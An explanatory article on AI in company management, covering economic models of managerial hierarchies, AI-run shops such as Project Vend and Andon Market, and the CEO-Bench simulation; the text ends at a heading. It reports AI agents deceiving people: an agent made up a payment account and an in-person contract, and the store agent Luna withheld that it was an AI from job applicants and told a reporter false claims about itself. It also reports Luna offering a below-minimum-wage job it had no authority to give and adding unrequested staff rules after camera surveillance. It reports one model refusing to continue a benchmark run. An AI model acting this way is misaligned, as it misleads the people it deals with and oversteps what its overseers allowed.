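# AI in company management and its effects on software engineers and middle managers

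## What managers, executives and developers do, and how AI could replace each

AI in company management is the use of artificial intelligence for work that managers and executives otherwise do, such as passing on information, assigning tasks, checking results and deciding where money goes. AI systems have run small shops, researchers have put AI in charge of simulated companies, and some large firms have reduced their number of managers while building AI into daily work. Over the same period, AI tools have written a growing share of software, which is the work of engineers whom many of those managers supervise. Both changes are happening inside the same firms, and it is unclear which group will lose jobs first or which will gain leverage over the others.

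Software developers, also called software engineers, design, write and test programs, review one another's changes, and keep existing systems working, which can mean getting up at night when a system fails. Most are individual contributors, employees with no one reporting to them.

A middle manager supervises others and also reports to a manager. Much of the job is telling the team what the firm wants and reporting back what the team has found out. Middle managers also divide, assign and check work, hire people, and train junior staff. Training is easy to leave out of a plan to replace managers because its results take years to appear.

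Executives set the firm's direction, divide money among competing uses and answer for the results to the board, the owners and sometimes a court. A chief executive may make only a few decisions a month that nobody else could have made, but somebody has to be held responsible when one goes wrong.

AI can take over part of any of these jobs without displacing anyone. Displacement means that fewer people are employed to do a kind of work because something else now does it. It can happen without dismissals if a firm stops hiring. Economists call AI a substitute for workers when it lowers demand for them, and a complement when it raises that demand. The same tool can complement one group and substitute for the group one level up.

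### How much a firm hands over

When a manager must choose which of several engineers will lead a new project, an AI system could assist by summarising each engineer's past work and leaving the judgement to the manager. It could recommend one engineer, give reasons and wait for approval. It could also decide by making the assignment and telling the team, and the manager would hear about it afterwards. In software development, AI could complete a line of code, propose a change that a person must approve, or act as an agent that writes, tests and releases the change by itself. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, code or payments. For an executive, AI might produce a forecast, draft a budget, or set the budget and notify the executive once it is in force.

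An AI system that only makes recommendations can easily end up making the decisions. A manager who reads each proposal and overrules one in five is still deciding, but if the manager approves two hundred a day and never overrules any, the firm could remove the approval step with little change in what happens. A record of how often people override the system is therefore much better evidence of who runs the firm than an organisation chart.

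Economic theory usually divides this range into two categories. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) distinguish autonomous AI, which can do production work as well as give advice, from non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. They note that most applications fall somewhere in between, such as Harvey, a legal AI tool that automates much document review and contract analysis but cannot argue a case in court. Their distinction differs slightly from the one between recommending and deciding, since an agent that writes code on its own may have no say over what the firm builds.

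### The firm as a knowledge hierarchy

The economist Luis Garicano proposed an explanation of why firms have managers that makes some effects of AI easy to calculate. His *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) starts from the difficulty of finding the person who knows how to solve a given problem. If that person were easy to find, every problem could go directly to the right expert. Instead, production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who spend their time only on exceptions. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, who once headed General Motors, describing his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

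There is some evidence that this arrangement raises output. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a model of this kind to data on what US lawyers earned and how they were organised, and estimated that working in hierarchies raised the industry's output by at least 30 per cent.

Suppose that each worker meets one problem a day, solves a share p of them alone and passes up the remaining 1 − p. Each request for help takes a manager a fraction h of a day, whether or not the manager turns out to know the answer. A team of n workers then sends up n(1 − p) requests a day, which take nh(1 − p) days of managerial time. One manager has one day to give, so nh(1 − p) = 1, and

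n = 1 / (h(1 − p)).

This n is the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. With p = 0.5 and h = 0.25, the span is 8, so a firm with 80 workers needs 10 managers. If an AI assistant for the workers raises p to 0.75, the span becomes 16 and the firm needs only 5 managers. Half the managers become unnecessary because workers bring them half as many questions, even though only the workers use the AI and none of the managers' own tasks has been automated. The effect grows as workers improve, because the span depends on the share of problems they fail to solve. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.875, an increase half as large, doubles the span again to 32.

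The opposite case starts with the same firm, which has 5 managers and 80 workers who solve three in four problems. This time, an AI agent handles the easiest 40 of the 80 daily problems without a worker. The other 40 occupy 40 workers, who solve 20 and pass up the same 20 hard ones as before, so all 5 managers are still fully busy. The number of workers halves, and the span of control falls from 16 workers per manager to 8. If the agent could solve everything the workers can, the workers would have nothing to add, and the agent could pass each exception straight to a manager.

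A firm that made both changes would go from 80 workers and 10 managers to 40 workers and 5 managers. Its span of control would stay at 8 workers per manager, so that ratio alone would not show that both groups had halved. This is a reason to ask for the headcounts of both groups whenever a company reports that its managers have more people under them.

This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the number of problems stays at 80. If cheaper software leads the firm to take on 160, all the lost jobs come back, at both levels. The second is that managers only answer hard questions. Suppose that coaching and evaluating each worker also takes an eighth of a manager's day, and that AI doesn't reduce that time. The span then rises from 4 to about 5.3 when p goes from 0.5 to 0.75. The firm with 80 workers goes from 20 managers to 15, a saving of a quarter instead of a half.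 Any plan for replacing managers, including the one at the payments company Block, therefore depends a great deal on how much of a real manager's week goes to answering questions and relaying information, and how much goes to coaching and evaluating people.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

The arithmetic above covers one firm and leaves out wages. Ide and Talamàs apply the same formula to a whole economy, in which people with different amounts of knowledge sort themselves into workers and "solvers", the model's managers. Each problem has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and a person with knowledge z can solve problems with difficulty below z. Firms have at most two layers. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

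The effect of agents that can work alone depends on how much they know. Ide and Talamàs call AI "basic" if it knows about as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived. Basic AI does routine work cheaply, so the most knowledgeable managers switch to supervising it, and the best human workers move up into problem-solving. A developer who used to write code and now directs agents and corrects their output has made this move. Those who remain workers become less productive because the managers who help them know less than their previous managers did.

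"Advanced" AI, which knows as much as someone who was a manager, moves people in the opposite direction, from management into routine work. Because it answers hard questions cheaply, the least knowledgeable managers return to routine work, and those who remain managers have wider spans of control. This is the case that resembles delayering, the removal of management levels between the top of a firm and its front-line staff. The same kind of technology can therefore reduce the number of workers at one stage of its development and the number of managers at a later one.

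In the earlier example, an agent that solves half of all problems rents for 0.5 units of output, because that is what it would produce alone. A person who can solve nine problems in ten can supervise 8 such agents. Together they produce 7.2 units, the agents cost 4, and the supervisor earns the remaining 3.2, compared with 0.9 for working alone. A person who knows exactly as much as the agents earns exactly what an agent costs, and Ide and Talamàs prove that this person always loses from the arrival of AI. The most knowledgeable people always gain, while the least knowledgeable gain only once AI is good enough, because before that they lose more from competing with it than they gain from its help.

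AI that can only advise cannot compete for routine work, and the least knowledgeable people, who use it in place of a human manager, gain more than they would from autonomous AI. The most knowledgeable earn less than they would with autonomous AI, and may end up worse off than with no AI at all. Total output is also lower than with autonomous AI, because some computing power sits idle. Ide and Talamàs use the contrast between the two kinds of AI to reconcile two seemingly contradictory sets of findings. Studies of AI assistants tend to find that weaker performers improve most, while Berger and colleagues found that job advertisements for entry-level office work fell after the release of ChatGPT and those for executives rose.

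These results are proofs about an imagined economy, and some of the assumptions directly affect who loses a job. In the main version of the model, work is unlimited, so displaced people always find another role. In an extension where computing power exceeds the work available, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while people who know more work on the problems it cannot solve. The most knowledgeable people are guaranteed to gain only if asking for help takes fairly little time and AI still fails at some problems. Once AI can solve everything, they lose as well. The model also treats each person's knowledge as fixed, so it cannot show what happens to the supply of future managers when juniors no longer learn on routine problems. It leaves out responsibility too, and represents an executive only as somebody who knows a lot.

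### Tools that inform and tools that connect

In Garicano's framework, technologies that make knowledge easier to access let people lower in a firm solve more problems themselves. Technologies that make communication easier let the firm rely more on the people at the top and less on what everyone else knows. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this on firms in the United States and seven European countries in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*. For plant managers, the information technology they studied was software that gathers a company's orders, stock and accounts in one place. For production workers, it was computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both were associated with more autonomy for their users and wider spans of control. Data networks, the communication technology, were associated with less autonomy for both workers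 and plant managers.

The published version of *The distinct effects* (2014) covers manufacturing firms. Its basic result is an association, which could arise because firms that give their staff more freedom also buy different software. Bloom and colleagues partly addressed this objection by using differences in telecommunication costs that arose from national regulation, which no single firm controls, and the findings held.

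Generative AI belongs to both categories. An assistant that explains unfamiliar code to a junior developer raises p. A system that reads every message and code change in the company and summarizes them for the chief executive each morning lowers h, and does a job that middle managers used to do. Both uses can reduce the number of middle managers, but the coding assistant leaves more decisions with developers, while the summary system moves them to the top. A fall in the number of managers is therefore not enough to show who has gained leverage.

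### The forecasts of 1958 and 1960

People have expected computers to shrink middle management for almost as long as businesses have used them. In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that within about thirty years middle management would shrink, large organisations would centralise again and top managers would take over more of the creative work.

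Early evidence on whether computers centralised decisions was mixed. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) described a manufacturer's parts division that had put the stock records of its 25 depots on a central computer. The division abolished 25 supervisory posts in the depots and created 3 at the home office. Depot staff now sent in their figures each day and waited at least five working days for the results, which the home office saw first. But Myers also reported a study of eight large companies that found no clear trend towards centralised decisions. In banking, for instance, computer analysis removed the need for a senior official to review investment decisions.

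The number of middle managers has mostly grown despite forecasts of their decline. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalled that a boom in middle management began just as experts were announcing its end, and remarked that few predictions had been "disproven so fast and so completely". Drucker then made a similar prediction in the 1980s, but the number of US managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90 per cent between 1983 and 2014, according to official figures in Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016). Those figures don't adjust for growth in the workforce as a whole, but Gavett and Sawhney (2025), in *What's the Future of Middle Management?*, report that middle managers' share of the US labour force has also risen. Research has not settled whether information technology reduces or increases the number of middle managers.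 *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 article in *Management Science*, described thirty years of inconsistent findings. One plausible reason is that the effect depends on who controls the technology, because top managers can use it to cut middle managers, while middle managers can use it to build up their own departments.

This record is a good reason to distrust announcements until headcounts confirm them. It is weaker evidence that AI, like the older systems, will not replace managers, because those systems moved and stored figures but could not answer the unusual questions that workers took to their managers.

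In a 1960 paper, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both artificial intelligence and the study of organisations, expected that machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation well within twenty-five years (Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). He was wrong about the date. His more durable argument was that this capacity would not settle who does what, because firms would divide work by comparative advantage, giving machines the tasks where their lead over people is greatest. If computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, with equal quality in both, firms would use computers for the investments and executives for the grievances, even though the computers were better at each.

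By this reasoning, AI would first replace people in the jobs where its advantage over them per unit of cost is largest, however prestigious those jobs are. Software development is a strong candidate because a program can be run and tested within seconds, while nobody may know for years whether a promotion or an acquisition was a mistake. But the argument holds only if computing power is scarce. If there is enough for AI to handle both the investments and the grievances with capacity to spare, there is no reason to leave the grievances to a person, and the outcome is closer to the unemployment in Ide and Talamàs's extension.

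### Three hypotheses

AI would replace developers first if agents can do routine software work alone but people still have to handle the exceptions. Evidence for this would be a fall in the number of developers relative to managers in the same firms, steepest among juniors and in the tasks firms give to agents, with no drop in software output. A fall in developer jobs alone would not be enough, because a company that had hired too many people a few years earlier would also cut developers.

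The second possibility is that AI replaces middle managers first, either because it lets workers solve more problems themselves or because it passes information to executives without going through managers. The number of managers per employee should then fall and stay down at firms that adopt AI, while the number of developers holds steady. Researchers would also need to find out what happened to the managers' old tasks. If the remaining managers work longer hours, or if nobody trains junior staff any more, the firm has cut management without replacing it.

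In the knowledge-hierarchy model, AI replaces executives last. It could still replace them first if their work is largely analysis that AI can do cheaply, and if owners and courts will accept that someone else, or no one, is accountable for that work. Because a firm has only one chief executive, the change would barely show in employment statistics, and the evidence would have to come from individual companies. An example would be a firm where an AI system sets prices, hires staff and controls a budget for a year or more, the people overseeing it are free to overrule it but seldom do, and the firm performs no worse than similar firms run by humans.

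## Shops run by AI, from a vending machine to a store with human staff

In a small shop, one manager chooses the stock, sets prices, deals with suppliers and customers, and supervises any staff, so a shop is a convenient place to test whether AI can manage. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, has set up several AI-run shops since 2025. The first, a joint project with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had no staff of its own. A later one hired people, and in August 2026 its AI manager recommended dismissing one of them.

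### Project Vend

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it for about a month in the spring of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, Claudius chose what to stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and never let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web and send emails, but the emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff posed as the wholesaler and charged it by the hour for restocking.

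A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a month of trading produces far more than that. Claudius therefore kept notes to look up later, for example on its balance and expected cash flow. Once information no longer fit within the limit, Claudius could use it only by looking it up in those notes.

The shop lost money. Its biggest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and sold a large batch for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send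 payments to an account it had made up.

Claudius was also very easy to persuade. Anthropic staff got discount codes by asking for them, and a few got items free, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it gave staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

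On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family, and promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this behavior.

Anthropic attributed much of the failure to Claude's training as a helpful assistant, which made it give in to customers too readily. Claude also lacked business tools, such as a customer database. Because these faults seemed fixable, and because an AI needs only to match human performance at a lower cost, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". The shop is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the only people who took instructions from Claude were Andon Labs employees, who billed it by the hour.

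### An AI chief executive for the shop

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* described a much better business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on 4.5. It had a customer database, a web browser, a stock list showing what it had paid for each item, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still had to ask a person before buying anything. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

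Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. But Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash's management.

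Garicano's model of the firm may explain why this layer of management added so little. Passing a problem up is worthwhile when the person above knows something the person below does not. But Cash ran on the same AI model as Claudius and, as Anthropic noted, had many of the same blind spots.

Telling Claudius to check the cost and delivery time of every new product before quoting for it worked better. Prices became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. An agent called Clothius, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, also did well, in Anthropic's view partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

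It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and chain of command along the way, with no clear boundary between the two phases. Its employees also grew tired of haggling, which would have helped the shop's margins even if Claudius had stayed the same.

Claudius remained weakest at judging people. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to recruit that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, another employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had backed a suggestion from a colleague, Mihir. Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this. Claudius and Cash were also ready to sign a contract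 fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

### Andon Market

By 2026 Andon Labs thought running vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to its post quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, at $7,500 a month, and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company card, with instructions to open a profitable store. The store, Andon Market, opened in April.

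The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna runs the store. Luna designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the opening hours and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints and games. It manages the store through email, a phone line, security cameras and the company card. Customers tell Luna what they are buying over a corded telephone, and Luna shows the total on an iPad. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

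Luna advertised for those attendants on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, on the grounds that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Luna began with two workers and had hired a third by August.

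None of the employees legally works for Luna. Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. The company promises that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but adds that this is the case "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

Luna was poor at scheduling. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. Moneywise reports that Luna also arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early on a Sunday, although the employee was not working that day. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* says that, through the cameras, Luna noticed a worker using a phone during a quiet hour and added stricter rules on phone use to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, called that moment "dystopian".

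Like Claudius, it made some bad purchases. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, then put 999 of them on sale. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a drop-down menu of countries.

In June two doctors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something while Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take cash or a card. The doctors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sometimes did not reply and sent payment links that failed. The mugs they finally received were broken. Any shop's payment system can fail, but a human manager would normally have authorised the employee to take cash.

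It is difficult to establish how much of this Luna does alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on Andon Market's website, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consulting "the Board", its term for the humans above it, when a tool breaks or a strategic question comes up. This is the division of labour in Garicano's model, with people at Andon Labs handling the exceptions. But Luna's account of its own independence is unreliable. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which was false, and that it had signed the lease, which required a human notary. The post was a reply to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from those of people, which would be better evidence than anecdotes.

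The store had made sales but no profit by August, and Andon Labs told The Next Web that it had never expected one. A photograph published on 2 December with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows an iPad displaying an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21. If this is what remains of the original $100,000, Luna has used up about $9,200 a month since April, including any money spent on fitting out the shop and buying the first stock. The rent would explain most of that if it comes out of the same account.

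### The dismissal

Luna wrote its staff handbook six days before it hired the employee it would later dismiss, according to TechFeed's summary of an article on the technology site The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would result in a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.

The employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once, when working alone, opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. It issued a series of warnings and arranged extra training, but over several months it took no step that put the employee's job at risk.

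*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026), an article on the local news site SFist that draws on Andon Labs' own post, describes problems with the employee besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. On another day the employee announced a second trip, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

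Andon Labs said the handbook had by this time "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company's staff told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), a reprint of a report by the business magazine Inc. Luna found the policy and recommended dismissing the employee.

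People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it. Petersson said the company would have intervened if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but did not consider it either. Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human delivered it. Luna then quickly sought a replacement and recommended a candidate who had missed their first interview and may not have been qualified.

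Andon Labs announced that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, but admitted that it "had to remind her to act". The admission is important because Luna only made a recommendation. People decided when to ask for it, whether to accept it and how to carry it out, and this distinction is relevant to the law of automated dismissal. The wording of the prompt also favoured one answer, since a human store manager whose employer asked whether somebody was "really the right fit" could easily guess the employer's opinion.

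Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other AI models. It reported that the most advanced would have reached the same verdict and that weaker ones would have been more hesitant. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the series of shops, because the situation stayed the same while the model changed. But it tests only the verdict, and Luna's failure was going months without considering whether the employee should stay. A human raises that question in the replay, so the replay cannot show whether a better model would have raised it unprompted.

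Reports differ on which model failed. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which PYMNTS had reported as Luna's model in April. Andon Labs may well have upgraded Luna after that, in which case more than one model missed the lateness.

### What the staff thought of it

An employee who had worked at the store from the start told Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". He was not unsettled by the dismissal of his colleague, whom he had found unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna could not run the store profitably. Other workers, however, called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

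A handful of people cannot represent employees in general, especially since an outside company guarantees their wages and reporters keep visiting. Luna had less power over its staff than most human store managers have. It could watch them through the cameras and write rules for them, but it depended on them for every physical task and could not dismiss anyone unless Andon Labs agreed. The employee who bought the snacks after Luna had withdrawn permission kept the job for the time being.

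### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under a lead agent called Mona. According to Fortune, when the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, all without human help.

Running a café proved harder for an AI. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of the first week of stock, when the AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

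### Weak models, or a hard job?

The simplest explanation for these failures is that the models were old and had poor memories. Project Vend supports this. Claudius had no special training as a shopkeeper, but it largely stopped losing money once it could see what it had paid for its stock and had to check costs before quoting prices. The lost handbook is an even easier problem, since ordinary timekeeping software can count late arrivals and send a warning after the third. A list of kitchen equipment in Mona's notes might have prevented the order for eggs. These failures are weak evidence of what AI managers will be unable to do in a few years. Newer models are already in use, and a KQED photograph shows that Luna was running on Claude Fable 5.2 by December 2026.

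Memory does not explain everything that happened with the late employee. Luna had detected the lateness, since it gave warnings and arranged training, and it could work out without a handbook that a shop loses customers by opening an hour late. Anthropic's diagnosis of Claudius fits better. The company wrote that its agents made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This tendency comes from training, and different training can change it, possibly by too much. Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in following goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. An agent that dismissed everyone who broke the rules would not have made Luna's mistake, but it would also be a bad manager, because a good manager has to find out why somebody keeps arriving late and decide how much patience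 that reason deserves.

Authority is the part of management that a better model is least likely to supply by itself. Employees usually obey a manager's instructions because they expect the manager to act if they don't. Luna had little authority, partly because it was lenient and partly because Andon Labs had deliberately kept the power to dismiss staff for itself. A company could already give an AI manager that power with today's models, but whether it should depends on who would be accountable for the result.

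Weak models and missing tools probably explain most of the bad shopkeeping but only part of the bad supervision. The most useful test would be to give a newer model an accurate attendance record and another unreliable employee, and see whether it does anything before a human prompts it.

Andon Labs is not a neutral observer. Barmann regards the store mainly as marketing for the company, and NBC News reported that the founders want to raise awareness of what leading AI systems can do. They gain attention from Luna's mistakes, such as buying 1,000 toilet covers, as well as from its successes, and they choose which of its conversations to publish. Their willingness to report embarrassing details makes their accounts more credible, as do the visits by journalists and the two doctors, whom the company did not select. But the accounts of the dismissal all rely heavily on Andon Labs' own records.

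One store shows that an AI agent can recruit staff, stock a shop and keep it open for eight months, with people ready to step in. But a single store cannot establish a failure rate, and the AI cannot be compared with a human manager because nobody ran the same shop with one. Sales are also a poor guide to how well the AI manages, since some customers come to see the AI and would never have visited an ordinary gift shop.

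Luna did not take anyone's job either, because the store would not exist without the experiment. Two or three people gained work as attendants. To judge whether an ordinary retailer could save a manager's wage this way, one would need to know how many hours a week people at Andon Labs spend prompting Luna, checking its decisions and fixing its mistakes. If they spend close to forty, they are doing the manager's job themselves.

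## AI in the chief executive's job: simulated companies and a planned real one

Running a shop like Andon Market involves many small decisions, most of which show results within days. A chief executive makes larger, riskier decisions that may take a year to show results, so testing an AI in that job at a real firm is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore mostly used simulated companies, where an agent can run the business for a year and a half of simulated time and then start again from the same point.

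### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The three Princeton researchers released the test in June 2026 and revised it in July. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent runs it for 500 simulated days, and its score is the cash left at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

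The agent manages NovaMind by writing and running Python programs. Its 34 tools let it set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for development and research, add server capacity, fund customer support, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. It can also search a database of 19 tables, including data on subscriptions, payments and support tickets. The agent can do as much as it likes in a simulated week, but at the start of each week the test software clears its record of its own actions and keeps only a memory file that the agent writes. Good notes are therefore as important for this agent as they were for Claudius.

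NovaMind's market has 26 customer groups. Each customer has a hidden budget and a hidden minimum quality, which rises with the price, and subscribes only if the product meets that minimum. On every billing day the customer checks again and may switch plans or cancel. The agent has to infer all this from sales, cancellations and complaints. Rivals keep raising the quality that customers expect, and they copy general improvements faster than improvements aimed at a single group.

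The number of new prospects that a group yields on a given day is, on average, roughly

reputation × room left in the market × outside conditions × (advertising + referrals).

Because these factors multiply, a mistake in one area wastes money in another. Suppose an agent advertises heavily before buying enough server capacity. The service slows down, customers cancel, and reputation falls. If reputation halves, the same advertising brings in half as many prospects. The agent pays for the advertising at once, but subscription money arrives only every 30 days.

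Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, and four went bankrupt every time. These are the July results for the leading models and a few others:

| Chief executive | Bankruptcies in 3 runs | Final cash, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no AI | n/a | $15.76 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.63 million |
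| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $71,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | $64,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | bankrupt by day 59 |

Judging a model by the best of its three runs is generous, because a real company gets only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed at around day 190, and Claude Fable 5's one bankruptcy came at about day 385. All three runs used the same random seed, so the differences in outcome probably came more from the agents' choices than from market luck.

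Two of the three profitable companies also ended with no customers. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Running a business down and keeping the cash makes sense if only cash counts, but few owners would want a chief executive to do it. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week, so it alone finished with something like a going concern.

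### How far to trust the scores

The program with fixed rules beat every model. It targeted a single group of customers, charged $12, $25 and $55 a month for its three plans, and spent $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and $750 a day advertising to it. If cash fell to $100,000, it stopped that spending. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rules on the same simulated market and reported the best, and the program always used the most effective advertising channel, which the agents had to discover for themselves. The result clearly shows that a simple, profitable strategy existed, but not whether such rules would do as well in a market their designers had never seen.

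No human ran NovaMind, so the scores cannot show whether a person would have done better. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could have made as much as $2.2 billion if it had won and kept nearly the whole market.

The July scores also replaced much higher ones. In June, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5, $27.8 million for Claude Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, all more than the fixed rules earned. One of Fable 5's three runs had ended early because the model refused to continue. The revised paper does not explain why the scores fell. The fixed rules earned exactly the same amount both times, which suggests that the market as a whole did not become harder, and that the change was in how the agents operated or in parts of the simulation that the rules do not interact with. Claude Fable 5 came first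 in both versions, but GPT-5.5 fell from third place to twelfth, so the exact amounts should be read with caution. The July table also predates Claude Fable 5.2, which was running Andon Market by December.

### How the simulated companies failed

Some agents were too cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 kept cutting its spending and waiting, and it steadily lost money. NovaMind has to lose money before it can make any. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 before growing to $12.6 million. Other agents built up cash and then lost it. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in one run but finished with $33,000.

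The weaker agents also judged their market poorly. An agent picking advertising channels at random would put 20 per cent of its budget for a customer group into the best one, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put in less. They also forecast their own cash four weeks ahead much less accurately than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 directed 88 per cent of its development money at particular customer groups, where rivals were slower to catch up, compared with 11 per cent for Grok 4.20.

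When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and Codex, two popular tools for programmers, the agents acted less often and earned less. The researchers suspect the cause was the tools' built-in instructions, which are written for software engineering. As with Claudius, a better setup might fix some of what looks like bad judgement.

However, NovaMind has no employees. The test treats product development as a daily expense, so the agent never has to hire an engineer, settle a dispute or fire anyone. The test also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. It measures how well an agent divides money among competing uses, which is one part of an executive's job.

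Agents did better in Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, a simulated start-up from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million over three runs and never went bankrupt. The agent has to meet a payroll and has employees with different skills, but they are entries in a list and cannot object to its decisions. Failing to spot bad clients caused 47 per cent of the bankruptcies in the benchmark, which recalls how easily Anthropic's staff talked Claudius into discounts. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate benchmark, also named CEO-Bench, that comes closer to office politics because a model has to reallocate resources after hearing conflicting recommendations from specialists who each know different things.

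### The simulated car maker of 2024

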